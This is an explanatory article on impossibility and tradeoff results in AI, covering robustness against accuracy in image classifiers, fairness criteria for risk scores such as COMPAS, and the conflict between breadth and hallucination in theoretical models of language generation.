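# Tradeoff impossibilities in AI: when safety, capability and controllability cannot all be maximised together

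## What a tradeoff impossibility is and how to read one

A tradeoff impossibility is a result showing that an AI system can fully have some of a set of desirable properties, but not all of them at the same time. Most of these properties concern safety, capability or controllability. Safety means avoiding harmful outcomes. Capability is how well a system performs tasks and how wide a range of tasks it can handle. Controllability is how reliably people can direct, correct or stop the system.

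An impossibility theorem is a proof that no system can meet a stated set of conditions under stated assumptions. In a tradeoff impossibility, the conditions are desirable properties, and a system can have some of them together but not all. Arrow's theorem on voting is the most famous example, and the theorems on fair risk scores are examples from machine learning.

When properties cannot all be maximised together, designers want to know which combinations are still possible. The Pareto frontier is the set of possible options where improving any property worsens at least one other. A relaxation weakens a property or an assumption, for example by requiring 99% accuracy instead of 100%, and may remove the impossibility.

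Readers also need some basic machine learning vocabulary. A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match outcomes, so that about 70% of the claims to which it gives a 70% probability turn out to be true. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model, usually on a smaller and more specific set of examples. In training from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's outputs, and developers use those judgments to train a second model, the reward model, to score outputs. The developers then train the original model to produce outputs that score highly.

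### Tradeoffs among the mechanisms of impossibility

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, collected more than forty results from logic, control theory, economics and AI safety and sorted them by the mechanism that produces the limit. They distinguish five:

- Deduction: no formal system or program can settle every question of a certain kind, as Turing showed for the question of whether a given program will ever halt.
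- Indistinguishability: different inner states produce the same observations, so no amount of data can tell them apart.
- Induction: a finite body of experience fits many different models of the world, and nothing in the data alone picks out the right one.
- Tradeoffs: no single option is best on every criterion.
- Intractability: a solution exists, but finding or running it would take more time, memory or computing power than anyone has.

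Only five of the entries in their table count as tradeoffs, where the designer can choose which property to sacrifice and how much of it. The other entries, such as Turing's result, leave no such choice. The same practical problem can fall under more than one mechanism, depending on how researchers pose it.

### Theorems, measured frontiers and informal arguments

People use the word "tradeoff" for claims of very different strength. A proof that properties conflict applies to every system that satisfies its assumptions, including systems nobody has built yet. Better engineering can get around the proof only by making one of the assumptions false, because the proof doesn't apply to systems that violate them.

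A measured frontier records the best combinations that existing methods have reached, and a better method may move it. An accurate image classifier, for example, can name the wrong object when an attacker alters each pixel very slightly. The usual defence, adversarial training, is to include such altered images in the training. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports the effect of raising the share of unaltered images in that mix, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. In a large network, accuracy on ordinary photographs rose from 94.19% to 94.56% while accuracy under the strongest attack fell from 48.27% to 46.63%, which is a movement along a frontier. In a smaller network, the same change raised accuracy both on ordinary photographs, from 92.08% to 92.77%, and under the strongest attack, from 43.45% to 44.85%,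 so the earlier setting had not been on the frontier.

An informal argument gives reasons to expect a conflict without proving it or measuring it systematically. Brcic and Yampolskiy's table shows whether each result has been proved, and it marks several well-known entries as unproved, including Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Some entries pair a broad claim with a much narrower proof. For example, Yampolskiy had argued elsewhere that humanity cannot remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that the proof rules out only perfect "explicit" control, in which the system takes expressed wishes literally, and only under degenerate conditions. They add that it would also rule out such control over human beings, or over oneself.

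### An example: accuracy and robustness

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves a tradeoff theorem short enough to follow in full. In its setup, a classifier sorts inputs into two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, also +1 or −1, which matches the label with probability p. It also has n weak features, where n is large. Each weak feature is a noisy number with standard deviation 1, whose mean is η in one class and −η in the other. Since η is tiny, a single weak feature is almost useless for telling the classes apart. But averaging the weak features cancels most of the noise, and once η reaches 3/√n, their average identifies the class more than 99% of the time.

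An attacker may shift every feature by up to 2η. That is far too little to change the strong feature from +1 to −1, but enough to make every weak feature look as though it came from the other class. The theorem is that any classifier with at least 1 − δ accuracy without an attack has at most δp/(1 − p) accuracy under attack.

The proof pairs attacked inputs with ordinary ones. Let A be the classifier's error rate on ordinary inputs whose strong feature is right, and B its error rate on ordinary inputs whose strong feature is wrong. The overall error is pA + (1 − p)B, which cannot exceed δ. The attack makes the weak features point the wrong way, so an attacked input whose strong feature is right is statistically identical to an ordinary input of the opposite class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier cannot treat the two differently, and any answer that is right for one is wrong for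 the other, so its accuracy on these attacked inputs is B. By the same reasoning, its accuracy on attacked inputs whose strong feature is wrong is A. Its total accuracy under attack is therefore pB + (1 − p)A, which is largest when A is zero and B is δ/(1 − p). Substituting those values gives the ceiling, pδ/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, B can be at most 20%, so the ceiling is 0.95 × 20%, or 19%. A classifier that is right 99% of the time on ordinary inputs must be wrong at least 81% of the time under attack. More training data would not help, because the conflict comes from the distribution of the inputs.

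Tsipras and colleagues also measured real networks. On CIFAR-10, a normally trained network had 92.20% accuracy on ordinary photographs and 0% when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 41.93% but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs to 79.57%. The paper's theorem is about an invented distribution, and Tsipras and colleagues argue only informally that it might explain these measurements.

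Two years later, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) challenged that link in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They call a distribution r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. For such data, they construct a classifier that measures the distance from an input to each class and picks the nearest. It is perfectly accurate, and it is robust because an attacker who moves the input by less than r cannot bring it closer to a wrong class than to its own. The distribution of Tsipras and colleagues is not separated, since its strong feature is sometimes wrong and the noise in its weak features is unbounded, so the same input can come from either class.

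Yang and colleagues then checked four image collections. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images from different classes differed by 0.212 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the usual attack size is 0.031. The narrowest gap, in a collection of house numbers (SVHN), was still three times the attack size after the researchers set aside three duplicate or very noisy images. They concluded that the tradeoff in image classification comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic. They acknowledged that they had measured samples and not the whole distribution, and that proving a good classifier exists does not show how to train one. Their own robust networks still lost eight to ten points of ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10.

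Later theory has strengthened the second caveat. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) proves that, even for well-separated data, a network may need a size exponential in the number of input dimensions to be robust on new examples, although a moderate size is enough for robustness on the training examples alone. In Brcic and Yampolskiy's terms, this turns a tradeoff into a case of intractability. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) gives tighter bounds on the number of parameters a network needs to fit its training data robustly. Once the protected regions around examples of different classes are large enough to overlap, the requirement contradicts itself and no network of any size can meet it.

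*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. On average, the robust models were 3.5 to 17.5 points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture, depending on the images and the type of attack. About half of those comparisons used a similar architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one; with exact matches only, the range is 4 to 14 points. Only two robust models beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. The most robust CIFAR-10 model reached 93.6% on ordinary images and 75.28% under attack. It did far better on both than the 2018 network, but was 5.9 points behind the best ordinary model on ordinary images. The newest model in the comparison dates from 2024.

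Researchers have since proposed better methods. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that, for training images near the boundary between classes, the strength of the attack applied during training affects ordinary accuracy but hardly affects robustness. Its method therefore weakens the attack on those images and adds a term to the training objective, and the paper reports gains in both robustness and accuracy over earlier methods. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (October 2026) still describes the tradeoff as hard to handle. For photographs, the evidence indicates that the best measured combinations of robustness and accuracy have improved greatly but that a tradeoff remains, though nobody has proved that it is unavoidable.

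### Four questions to ask of any result

The dispute suggests four questions to ask about any claimed tradeoff: how each property is defined, which assumption the proof depends on, whether the conflict remains if small violations of the properties are allowed, and what someone must give up to avoid it.

The definition of a term can settle a dispute about a tradeoff before any mathematics is done. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that, under a stricter definition of an adversarial example, the attack in Tsipras and colleagues' construction does not produce one. A similar problem affects the standard robustness score for CIFAR-10. In a small human study, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that people agreed with the original label on about 90% of attacked images. The attack had changed the rest so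 much that the original label no longer fitted, so a model would have to give wrong answers on those images to get a perfect score.

The robustness theorem assumes that an attack can make an input of one class look like an ordinary input of the other. The proof depends on pairing attacked inputs with ordinary ones, so it fails without this assumption. The computer scientist Richard Lipton, quoted in *Impossibility theorems in AI*, complains that people who prove impossibility results are often careless about their assumptions. If no method of type X can solve a problem, he advises looking closely at methods outside X and checking whether X really covered all the possible approaches.

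Tolerance matters because some theorems rule out only perfection. Brcic and Yampolskiy observe that limits on AI become much less strict once people accept guarantees that are probable rather than certain. The robustness theorem still applies at 99% ordinary accuracy, where accuracy under attack can be at most 19%. But that ceiling rises to 76% when ordinary accuracy drops to 96%, and at 95% a classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% both with and without an attack. Many designers would accept losing four points of ordinary accuracy to gain 76 points of robustness.

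The sacrifice a tradeoff requires depends on the setting. In the invented problem, one must give up the information in the weak features. With photographs, achieving both properties can require more data, larger networks or more computation, and the amounts may be enormous. The 2024 scaling study estimated that matching human robustness on CIFAR-10 with the methods of the time would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced chips. The alternative is to accept less of one property, and the choice depends on how often each kind of input occurs. Yang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which meets ordinary street signs all the time and maliciously altered ones rarely, so its designer might be tempted to forgo robustness altogether.

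## Risk scores: several kinds of fairness, and accuracy

A risk score estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime, default on a loan, fail a school year or develop a disease. Courts, banks, schools and hospitals use such scores to decide whom to detain, lend to or help. They want the scores to be accurate and fair to different groups, but fairness has several reasonable definitions. Two theorems from 2016 and 2017 show that, outside special cases, no score can meet the main definitions together. Researchers who studied educational and employment tests had already found similar incompatibilities in the 1960s and 1970s, as Smola and Smola recall in *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026).

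### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial score that some American courts use when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. It rates each defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016 ProPublica journalists reported that it was biased against Black defendants, and explained their method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 for Broward County, Florida, and compared them with criminal records from the next two years. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and any score above 4 as "higher risk".

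Four measures describe how such a label performs in a group. The table defines them and gives the values for Broward County.

| Measure | Black defendants (3,696) | White defendants (2,454) |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share of the group who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate (FPR): share of non-reoffenders with a higher-risk label | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (FNR): share of reoffenders with a low-risk label | 28% | 48% |
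| Positive predictive value (PPV): share of people with a higher-risk label who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

The journalists complained about the disparities in the two middle rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have a higher-risk label, and white reoffenders were much more likely than Black reoffenders to have a low-risk label.

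Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, rejected the finding of racial bias outright in its *Response to ProPublica*. It pointed to the last row, where the PPV was about the same in both groups. This property is called predictive parity, and it meant that a higher-risk label was about as reliable for Black defendants as for white ones. Other critics of the journalists checked calibration within groups, which in this debate means that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate regardless of group. COMPAS passed that test too. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues found in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) that 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants with a score of 7 reoffended.

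Both sides had correct figures, but they answered different questions. A judge who sees a higher-risk label wants to know how often such labels are right, which is the PPV. The FPR matters to a defendant who will not reoffend, because it is the chance of getting the label anyway.

They also argued about the sample. In ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, the journalists denied manipulating the data and said they had included people with less than two years of records only in an analysis that accounts for time. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later reported a different problem, a mistake in assembling the two-year dataset that inflated the overall share of reoffenders from 36.2% to 45.1%. The base rates and PPVs in the table are therefore too high, but the mistake has little effect on the FPR and FNR, so the journalists' main finding stands.

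### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the unequal error rates followed from the equal PPVs. Take a group of N people with base rate p. Of these, pN reoffend, and the label catches a share 1 − FNR of them, which makes (1 − FNR)pN correct higher-risk labels. The PPV is the share of higher-risk labels that are correct, so each correct label comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones on average. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

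FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR)

This equation follows from the definitions of the terms, so it holds for any label in any group. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are equal, and any difference in base rates must produce a difference in FPR.

Suppose a higher-risk label has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3. In the first group, 500 people reoffend and 350 of them are labelled higher-risk. Since 70% of higher-risk labels are correct, there are 500 such labels, and 150 of them are false. The other 500 people in the group do not reoffend, so the FPR is 150 out of 500, or 30%. In the second group, 300 people reoffend, 210 of them are labelled higher-risk, and 90 of the 300 higher-risk labels are false. But 700 people in this group do not reoffend, so the FPR is about 13%.

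The same calculation can be done for COMPAS, which had a PPV of 61% and an FNR of 37% across all defendants in the journalists' sample. If both values had been the same for Black and white defendants, the FPR would still have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants, because the base rates differ. If both groups instead had the overall error rates, an FPR of 32% and an FNR of 37%, a higher-risk label would be correct for 67% of the Black defendants who had it and 56% of the white ones. A judge would then have a reason to take the label less seriously for white defendants.

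The equation has one exception besides equal base rates. If every higher-risk label is correct, the FPR is zero in both groups and the FNRs can be equal too, but no one expects a tool that predicts crime to be that accurate.

Chouldechova also calculated how an error-rate gap affects penalties when a court gives one penalty to low-risk defendants and a harsher one to high-risk defendants. The average difference in penalty between two groups is the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference in how often the groups get the high-risk label. If the sentences were one year and three years, then given the FPRs in the table, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about five months more on average than white defendants who would not reoffend. Her calculation covers only penalties, and in programmes that use risk scores to decide who gets extra support, a false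 positive may be a benefit.

### The theorem for scores

A higher-risk label depends on where someone draws the line, and one might hope that a full set of probabilities avoids the conflict. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that it does not. They consider scores between 0 and 1 and three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: the scores, read as probabilities, match the actual rates of reoffending in each group separately. (This is stricter than the check on COMPAS, which only compared the two groups with each other.)
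- Balance for the positive class: people who will reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who will not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions extend equal error rates to scores. By the theorem, all three conditions can hold in only two cases. One is perfect prediction, where the information about each person settles whether they will reoffend. The other is equal base rates, where giving everybody the base rate as their score satisfies all three conditions but does not tell people apart.

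Smola and Smola's route to the theorem needs only averages. If a score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p. Let x be the average score of reoffenders and y the average score of everyone else. By the balance conditions, x and y are the same in both groups. So in each group

p = px + (1 − p)y

Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives (p₁ − p₂) = (p₁ − p₂)(x − y). If the base rates differ, x − y must be 1. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, every reoffender must then have a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0, which is perfect prediction.

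The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to judges as much as to algorithms. It holds even for someone who knows the true probability for every combination of recorded characteristics. A larger sample of defendants therefore cannot remove the conflict, though better information about each person would bring prediction closer to perfect.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if a score nearly meets the three conditions, it must be nearly perfect or the base rates must be nearly equal. Suppose calibration is exact, but the average scores of reoffenders can differ between the groups by up to t, and so can those of non-reoffenders. The algebra above then gives x − y ≥ 1 − t/|p₁ − p₂|. With the 12-point gap in the COMPAS data and a tolerance of 5 points, reoffenders would have to score at least 58 points higher on average than non-reoffenders, on a scale of 100.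 If the two COMPAS labels are turned into probabilities using the journalists' counts, the difference is under 9 points. Once the tolerance reaches 12 points, the inequality no longer rules anything out.

### What fairness costs in accuracy

Requiring even a single definition of fairness can also make a score less accurate. Corbett-Davies and colleagues studied the decision to detain a defendant before trial. Suppose that detaining someone with risk r prevents r violent crimes on average and does harm equivalent to c violent crimes. The net benefit is r − c, so the court does the most good by detaining everyone whose risk is above c and nobody else, which means using the same threshold for all groups. Maximising accuracy also requires a single threshold. Predicting that a person will reoffend is right with probability r and predicting the opposite is right with probability 1 − r, so the most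 accurate rule puts the threshold at 50% for everyone.

A single risk threshold usually produces different detention rates in different groups. In Broward County, a larger share of Black defendants had high estimated risks, partly because more of them had prior arrests. A threshold that detained 30% of all defendants would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those not later arrested for a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

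To equalise detention rates or FPRs, a court has to use a higher threshold for Black defendants than for white ones. It then releases some people who are riskier than some it detains. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that group-specific thresholds are the best way to achieve either kind of equality. They then estimated the effects with a new risk model, trained on 3,377 defendants without using race, while keeping the share of people detained at 30%. Compared with a single threshold, equal detention rates raised violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 9%, and 17% of the detainees were people whom the single threshold would have released. The figures were 7% and 14% for equal FPRs, and 4% and 10% for a milder requirement, equal detention rates among people with a similar number of prior convictions.

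This tension can arise even when base rates are equal. Two groups can have the same average risk while one has more people at the extremes, and a single threshold will then detain more people from that group. With equal base rates, a score can avoid the conflict in the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, but equal treatment may still require a tradeoff. The estimates also use a measure of benefit that covers only immediate effects, treats all violent crimes as equally harmful and assumes that every detention imposes the same burden.

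When base rates differ, requiring equal selection rates would make even a perfect predictor less accurate. Zhao and Gordon (2022), as summarised by Smola and Smola, showed that in this case any classifier built on features without group information must make errors. Simple counting gives a lower bound on the errors of any rule that flags the same share q of both groups. In a group where a share p reoffends, the rule must be wrong about at least |q − p| of the people, because it flags too many or too few. The two groups' error rates therefore add up to at least |p₁ − p₂|, or 12 points at the base rates in the COMPAS data. The actual COMPAS error rates, 36% for Black defendants and 33% for white defendants, add up to 69 points. The bound therefore rules out perfect accuracy, but it is little help in estimating how much accuracy a score as inaccurate as COMPAS would lose under equal selection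 rates.

Smola and Smola prove a more general bound for yes-or-no decisions. They define unfairness as the gap between the groups in the share of people flagged, plus the larger of the two gaps in error rates. They measure how informative the decision is by the true positive rate (the share of reoffenders flagged) minus the FPR. The unfairness must be at least this difference multiplied by the gap in base rates. For the COMPAS label, the difference is 29 points for white defendants and slightly less for Black defendants, so the minimum unfairness is about 3.5 points. The actual unfairness is about 45 points. Most of the disparity in COMPAS was therefore avoidable on this measure, but the measure ignores predictive parity. Reducing the gaps this way widens the gap in what a higher-risk label means, as the calculation with equal error rates showed.

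Studies of public programmes have found much smaller losses than the Broward County estimates. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) tested a method on four policy problems and found models with equal FNRs and no real loss of PPV. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, report the explanation Rodolfa and colleagues proposed: such programmes can help only a limited number of people and judge a model by the people at the top of its list. When there are more high-risk people than places, swapping a few near the cut-off probably changes little. These studies equalised FNRs but did not require equal FPRs, so they don't contradict Chouldechova. In Smola and Smola's tests on income and COMPAS data, fully equal error rates lost information only in the group that was easier to predict, compared with the most informative single threshold for each group.

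Some of the measured loss of accuracy from making scores fairer may also be an illusion. The COMPAS data record arrests, and the police don't arrest everyone who commits a crime. A 2013 study of another risk score, quoted by ProPublica, suggested that bias in the justice system may distort the measurement of "true" recidivism. If 40% of each of two groups reoffend, but the police catch 90% of reoffenders in one group and 65% in the other, the records will show base rates of 36% and 26%. A score that identified every reoffender would flag 40% of both groups, and checking it against the records would show errors of 4% and 14%. A score that predicted arrests perfectly would look flawless, although it missed 35% of the reoffenders in the second group. Replacing the second score with the first would make the predictions more accurate, but it would look like sacrificing accuracy for fairness.

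The argument is sound where the records are biased in this way, but we cannot tell from arrest data alone how biased they are. If the groups' true base rates also differ, the theorems apply to the true outcomes too, though the gap between those rates is different from the gap in the records.

### Allowing small differences

Bell and colleagues object that the theorems demand exact equality, while people who use scores usually accept small differences. They first consider requiring accuracy, FPR and FNR each to be equal between groups to within a tolerance γ. The gap in base rates then adds only the constraint that the FPR and the FNR may differ from each other by no more than 2γ divided by that gap. With base rates of 30% and 50% and a tolerance of 5 points, the limit is 50 points, and three quarters of all combinations of FPR and FNR are possible. With the same tolerance and a base-rate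 gap of 10 points, every combination is possible.

But equal accuracy is easier to satisfy than equal PPV. Accuracy, FPR and FNR can all be exactly equal across groups with different base rates, as long as the FPR equals the FNR. Bell and colleagues therefore also studied PPV, where they found no simple formula and instead counted the possible combinations of rates on a grid by computer. With no tolerance, solutions existed only when the base rates were equal. Allowing a tolerance of 10 points raised the count from 3,640 to 199,314. A tolerance of 5 points left many solutions when the base rates differed by less than 20 points.

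They then looked for such solutions in five real datasets: Ukrainian school-leaving tests, Portuguese school results, Taiwanese loans, diabetes symptoms in Bangladesh and American census data. For each task, they used a solver to pick a set number of people so that the FPR, FNR and PPV were nearly equal across groups, with at least 30% of the picks wrong. Of the 32 combinations of outcome and sensitive attribute, 29 had a solution for at least one list size. One of the three exceptions was a German test, where 27% of rural students and 9% of urban students were in the target class. In a census task on travel time, the base rates for racial groups differed more, by 21 percentage points, but they were closer to 50%, and solutions existed for lists covering 5% to 55% of the people.

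The solver had access to the outcomes when it made its picks, whereas a real model can use only information available in advance. Bell and colleagues argue that a model could in principle make the same picks, but they leave open how to find one. Their result shows that a nearly fair selection is mathematically possible, but not that any available score provides one.

A fixed tolerance also allows larger relative differences when the rates are low. Suppose the base rates are 51% and 39%, and a rule flags 30% of the reoffenders in each group, with FPRs of 10% and 5%. The PPVs are then 76% and 79%. Every gap is within 5 points, so the rule passes. Yet a person who will not reoffend is twice as likely to be flagged in the first group, which is about the ratio that started the COMPAS dispute. Whether the difference is acceptable depends on whether one cares about the number of people affected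 or their relative chances.

### When people respond to the score

The theorems also treat base rates as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, people decide whether to comply with a rule based on how they expect the system to classify them and the consequences they expect to follow. An institution can then change the base rates by changing those consequences, such as the size of a fine or a benefit.

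They use this to build a system with equal error rates and equal PPVs. The first step adds some randomness to the classification so that the true positive and false positive rates match across groups. The second step adjusts the consequences for each group until the groups comply at the same rate, which makes their base rates equal. Equal base rates and equal error rates imply equal PPVs by Chouldechova's equation. The theorems still hold because equal base rates are one of their exceptions.

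The drawback is that two people with the same classification may face different consequences because they belong to different groups. If compliance is harder for one group, for example, the institution might have to offer people in that group a larger reward or threaten them with a larger fine. Penn and Patty treat equal consequences as a separate fairness criterion and add a fourth about the incentives that the system creates. They prove that the four criteria cannot in general all be met at once, although they can be in a broad range of circumstances.

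The construction also requires people to change their behaviour, not just the data the classifier receives. A person who learns to give better answers on a questionnaire may get a lower score, but the base rate stays the same. For COMPAS, a court would have to set penalties that changed how often people reoffended and that differed by race, which would raise obvious problems under anti-discrimination law. The approach is easier to imagine for fines that rise with income, an existing practice that Penn and Patty mention.

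### Checklists of criteria

Meeting one definition of fairness doesn't prove that a system is fair. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe an official who wants to release every white defendant while appearing neutral. In their example, 20% of each group reoffend and the official detains anyone whose estimated risk is above 30%. For Black defendants, he uses prior arrests to separate people with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%. For white defendants, he ignores prior arrests and gives everyone a risk of 20%. The score is calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, but he never detains a white defendant.

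Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of fairness criteria can rule out every difference between two groups. They call this the Pokémon theorem, after the slogan about catching them all. In the basic version, each criterion compares the average of some quantity in the two groups. Suppose the only criterion is that the groups have the same average number of prior arrests. Everyone in one group might have three arrests, while half of the other group has none and half has six. These groups meet the criterion but differ in the share of people with more than five arrests. If a second criterion requires that share to be equal too, another pair of groups can meet both criteria and still differ.

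The proof represents the difference between the groups' data as a vector in a space with infinitely many dimensions, and each criterion as a direction in that space. A criterion holds when the difference vector is perpendicular to its direction. If the list of criteria is finite, the vector can be perpendicular to every direction on it without being zero. The vector's own direction then gives another criterion, which does not hold. This result applies even when base rates are equal, so it is distinct from the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues. The proof assumes that any difference in the data counts. If people care only about the averages of ten recorded characteristics, for example, ten criteria are enough.

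An infinite list can be complete, but complete lists run into the older conflicts again. They can guarantee that a score has the same distribution in both groups, that it has the same distribution among people with the same outcome, or that a given score means the same thing in both groups. Smola and Smola show that when the groups' base rates differ, the first and third guarantees can never hold together, and either can hold with the second only if the score is useless or perfect.

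Under the theorem, every difference between two groups counts as potential unfairness, but many differences have nothing to do with how a system treats people. A court could reasonably ignore a violated criterion that compares an obscure combination of age and arrest dates. The gap can also be small in practice. Smola and Smola calculated which criteria would capture most of the variation in the COMPAS data, and after accounting for the best two, the remaining difference between Black and white defendants was too small to measure.

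## Language models: avoiding false output while covering everything true

A language model learns from a large collection of text and produces new, similar text. Some of that text is fluent but false, which researchers call hallucination. A model could avoid hallucinating by saying very little. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) gives the example of a model whose only output is "I am a language model". But people also want breadth, the ability to produce the full range of valid statements. Theorems published since 2024 show that a model that learns only from valid examples usually cannot achieve full breadth without hallucinating.

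### Generation in the limit

The theorems concern a game that *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) adapted from older work on language learning. A "language" in this game is any infinite set of strings, such as grammatical sentences, true statements or numbers. The learner has a list of candidate languages and can check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate. An opponent secretly picks one candidate as the true language and lists its strings one by one, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each one, the learner outputs a string that the opponent has not yet listed, and it is not told whether that output is right. The learner succeeds if all its outputs from some point on belong to the true language.

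In the older version, which Mark Gold introduced in 1967, the learner has to name the true language. Gold proved that this is impossible even for some simple collections of languages, and Dana Angluin later determined exactly which collections make it possible. Generating is far easier. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that it is possible for every countable collection, meaning any collection whose languages one can number 1, 2, 3 and so on.

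Suppose that for each n = 0, 1, 2, and so on, language n contains all integers from −n upward, and that one further language contains all integers. A learner can always generate safely by naming a number larger than any listed so far, but it can't identify the language. If the smallest number so far is −5, the true language could be language 5, any later one, or the one containing all integers.

In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general method, the learner looks at the first t candidates at step t and discards any that lack a string the opponent has listed. A remaining candidate is "critical" if all its strings also belong to every remaining candidate before it. The learner outputs a new string from the last critical candidate.

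This works because only finitely many candidates come before the true language on the list. If one of them lacks a true string, the learner discards it when that string appears. After finitely many steps, though the learner never finds out how many, all the earlier candidates that remain contain the whole true language, so the true language is critical from then on. Any critical candidate further down the list is a subset of the true language, so the last critical candidate contains only true strings.

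This method gives up breadth. Suppose the list starts with the language of all integers, followed by languages 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the smallest number listed so far is −5, the last critical candidate is language 5. That is correct if language 5 is the true one, but if the true language is all integers, the learner only ever produces numbers above the smallest it has seen and leaves out infinitely many others. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compared this to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a few kinds of output, and asked whether every successful method must give up breadth.

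### Why full breadth requires identification

Researchers let the generator output a set of strings at each step, representing everything it might generate. The generator has exact breadth if, from some point on, this set contains all the unlisted strings of the true language and nothing else.

No generator can achieve this for the integer example. The opponent starts by listing 0, 1, 2 and so on. Since language 0 might be the true one, the generator must eventually output only non-negative numbers. The opponent then lists −1 and continues with larger positive numbers until the generator's set matches language 1, then lists −2, and repeats this for each language in turn. If the generator never matches one of these languages, the opponent keeps listing that language forever and the generator fails. If it matches them all, the opponent ends up listing every integer, and the generator has left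 out infinitely many negative numbers at infinitely many steps. It could include those numbers earlier, but they would be false if one of the numbered languages were the true one.

Kalavasis and colleagues proved that the same conflict arises in every collection that is not identifiable. Their first proof assumed that a program can determine whether the generator could ever output a given string. If the generator had exact breadth, a learner could use this program to compare the generator's set with each candidate language on more and more strings. Every wrong candidate ahead of the true one would eventually show a mismatch, so the learner would identify the language, which is impossible in such a collection. The assumption holds for large language models and other systems that produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

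Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, studied the same question and found, without that assumption, a collection on which every generator fails. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, then removed the assumption for all countable collections, showing that exact breadth is possible if and only if the collection is identifiable.

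Angluin's test for identifiability requires each language to have a "tell-tale", a finite set of its strings that no smaller candidate inside that language fully contains. For language 5, the number −5 is enough. The language of all integers has no tell-tale, because any finite set of integers fits into one of the numbered languages. Without that language, the conflict would disappear, because the learner could take the smallest number seen so far as the boundary and would eventually be right. Most collections of interest fail the test, including the regular languages, which a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise and which are much simpler than human languages.

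### Weaker breadth and stability

Kalavasis and colleagues also studied relaxations of the requirement to produce every true string. Approximate breadth allows the generator to miss finitely many true strings but still forbids false ones. Unambiguous generation allows both omissions and false strings, as long as the generator's set differs from the true language in fewer strings than from any other candidate. Even so, unambiguous generation is possible only for identifiable collections, just like exact breadth.

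Approximate breadth is somewhat easier. Suppose the candidates are the set of all positive integers and every set formed by removing exactly one of them. This collection is not identifiable, but a generator can achieve approximate breadth by outputting every unlisted number except the smallest. If 7 is missing from the true language, it eventually becomes the smallest unlisted number, and the generator's set is then exactly right. If nothing is missing, the generator leaves out only one true number at each step.

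Kalavasis and colleagues call the corresponding requirement the weak Angluin condition. Under this condition, a smaller candidate can contain a language's tell-tale if the candidate lacks only finitely many of that language's strings. The earlier integer example and the regular languages fail even this condition. The table shows which countable collections allow each combination of omissions and errors.

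| True strings the generator covers | No false strings | Finitely many false strings | Infinitely many false strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Identifiable collections | Weak condition | Every collection |
| All but finitely many | Weak condition | Weak condition | Every collection |
| Infinitely many | Every collection | Every collection | Every collection |

The right-hand column is trivial because a generator can cover everything true by outputting every possible string. Allowing a finite number of errors helps only for collections that meet the weak condition.

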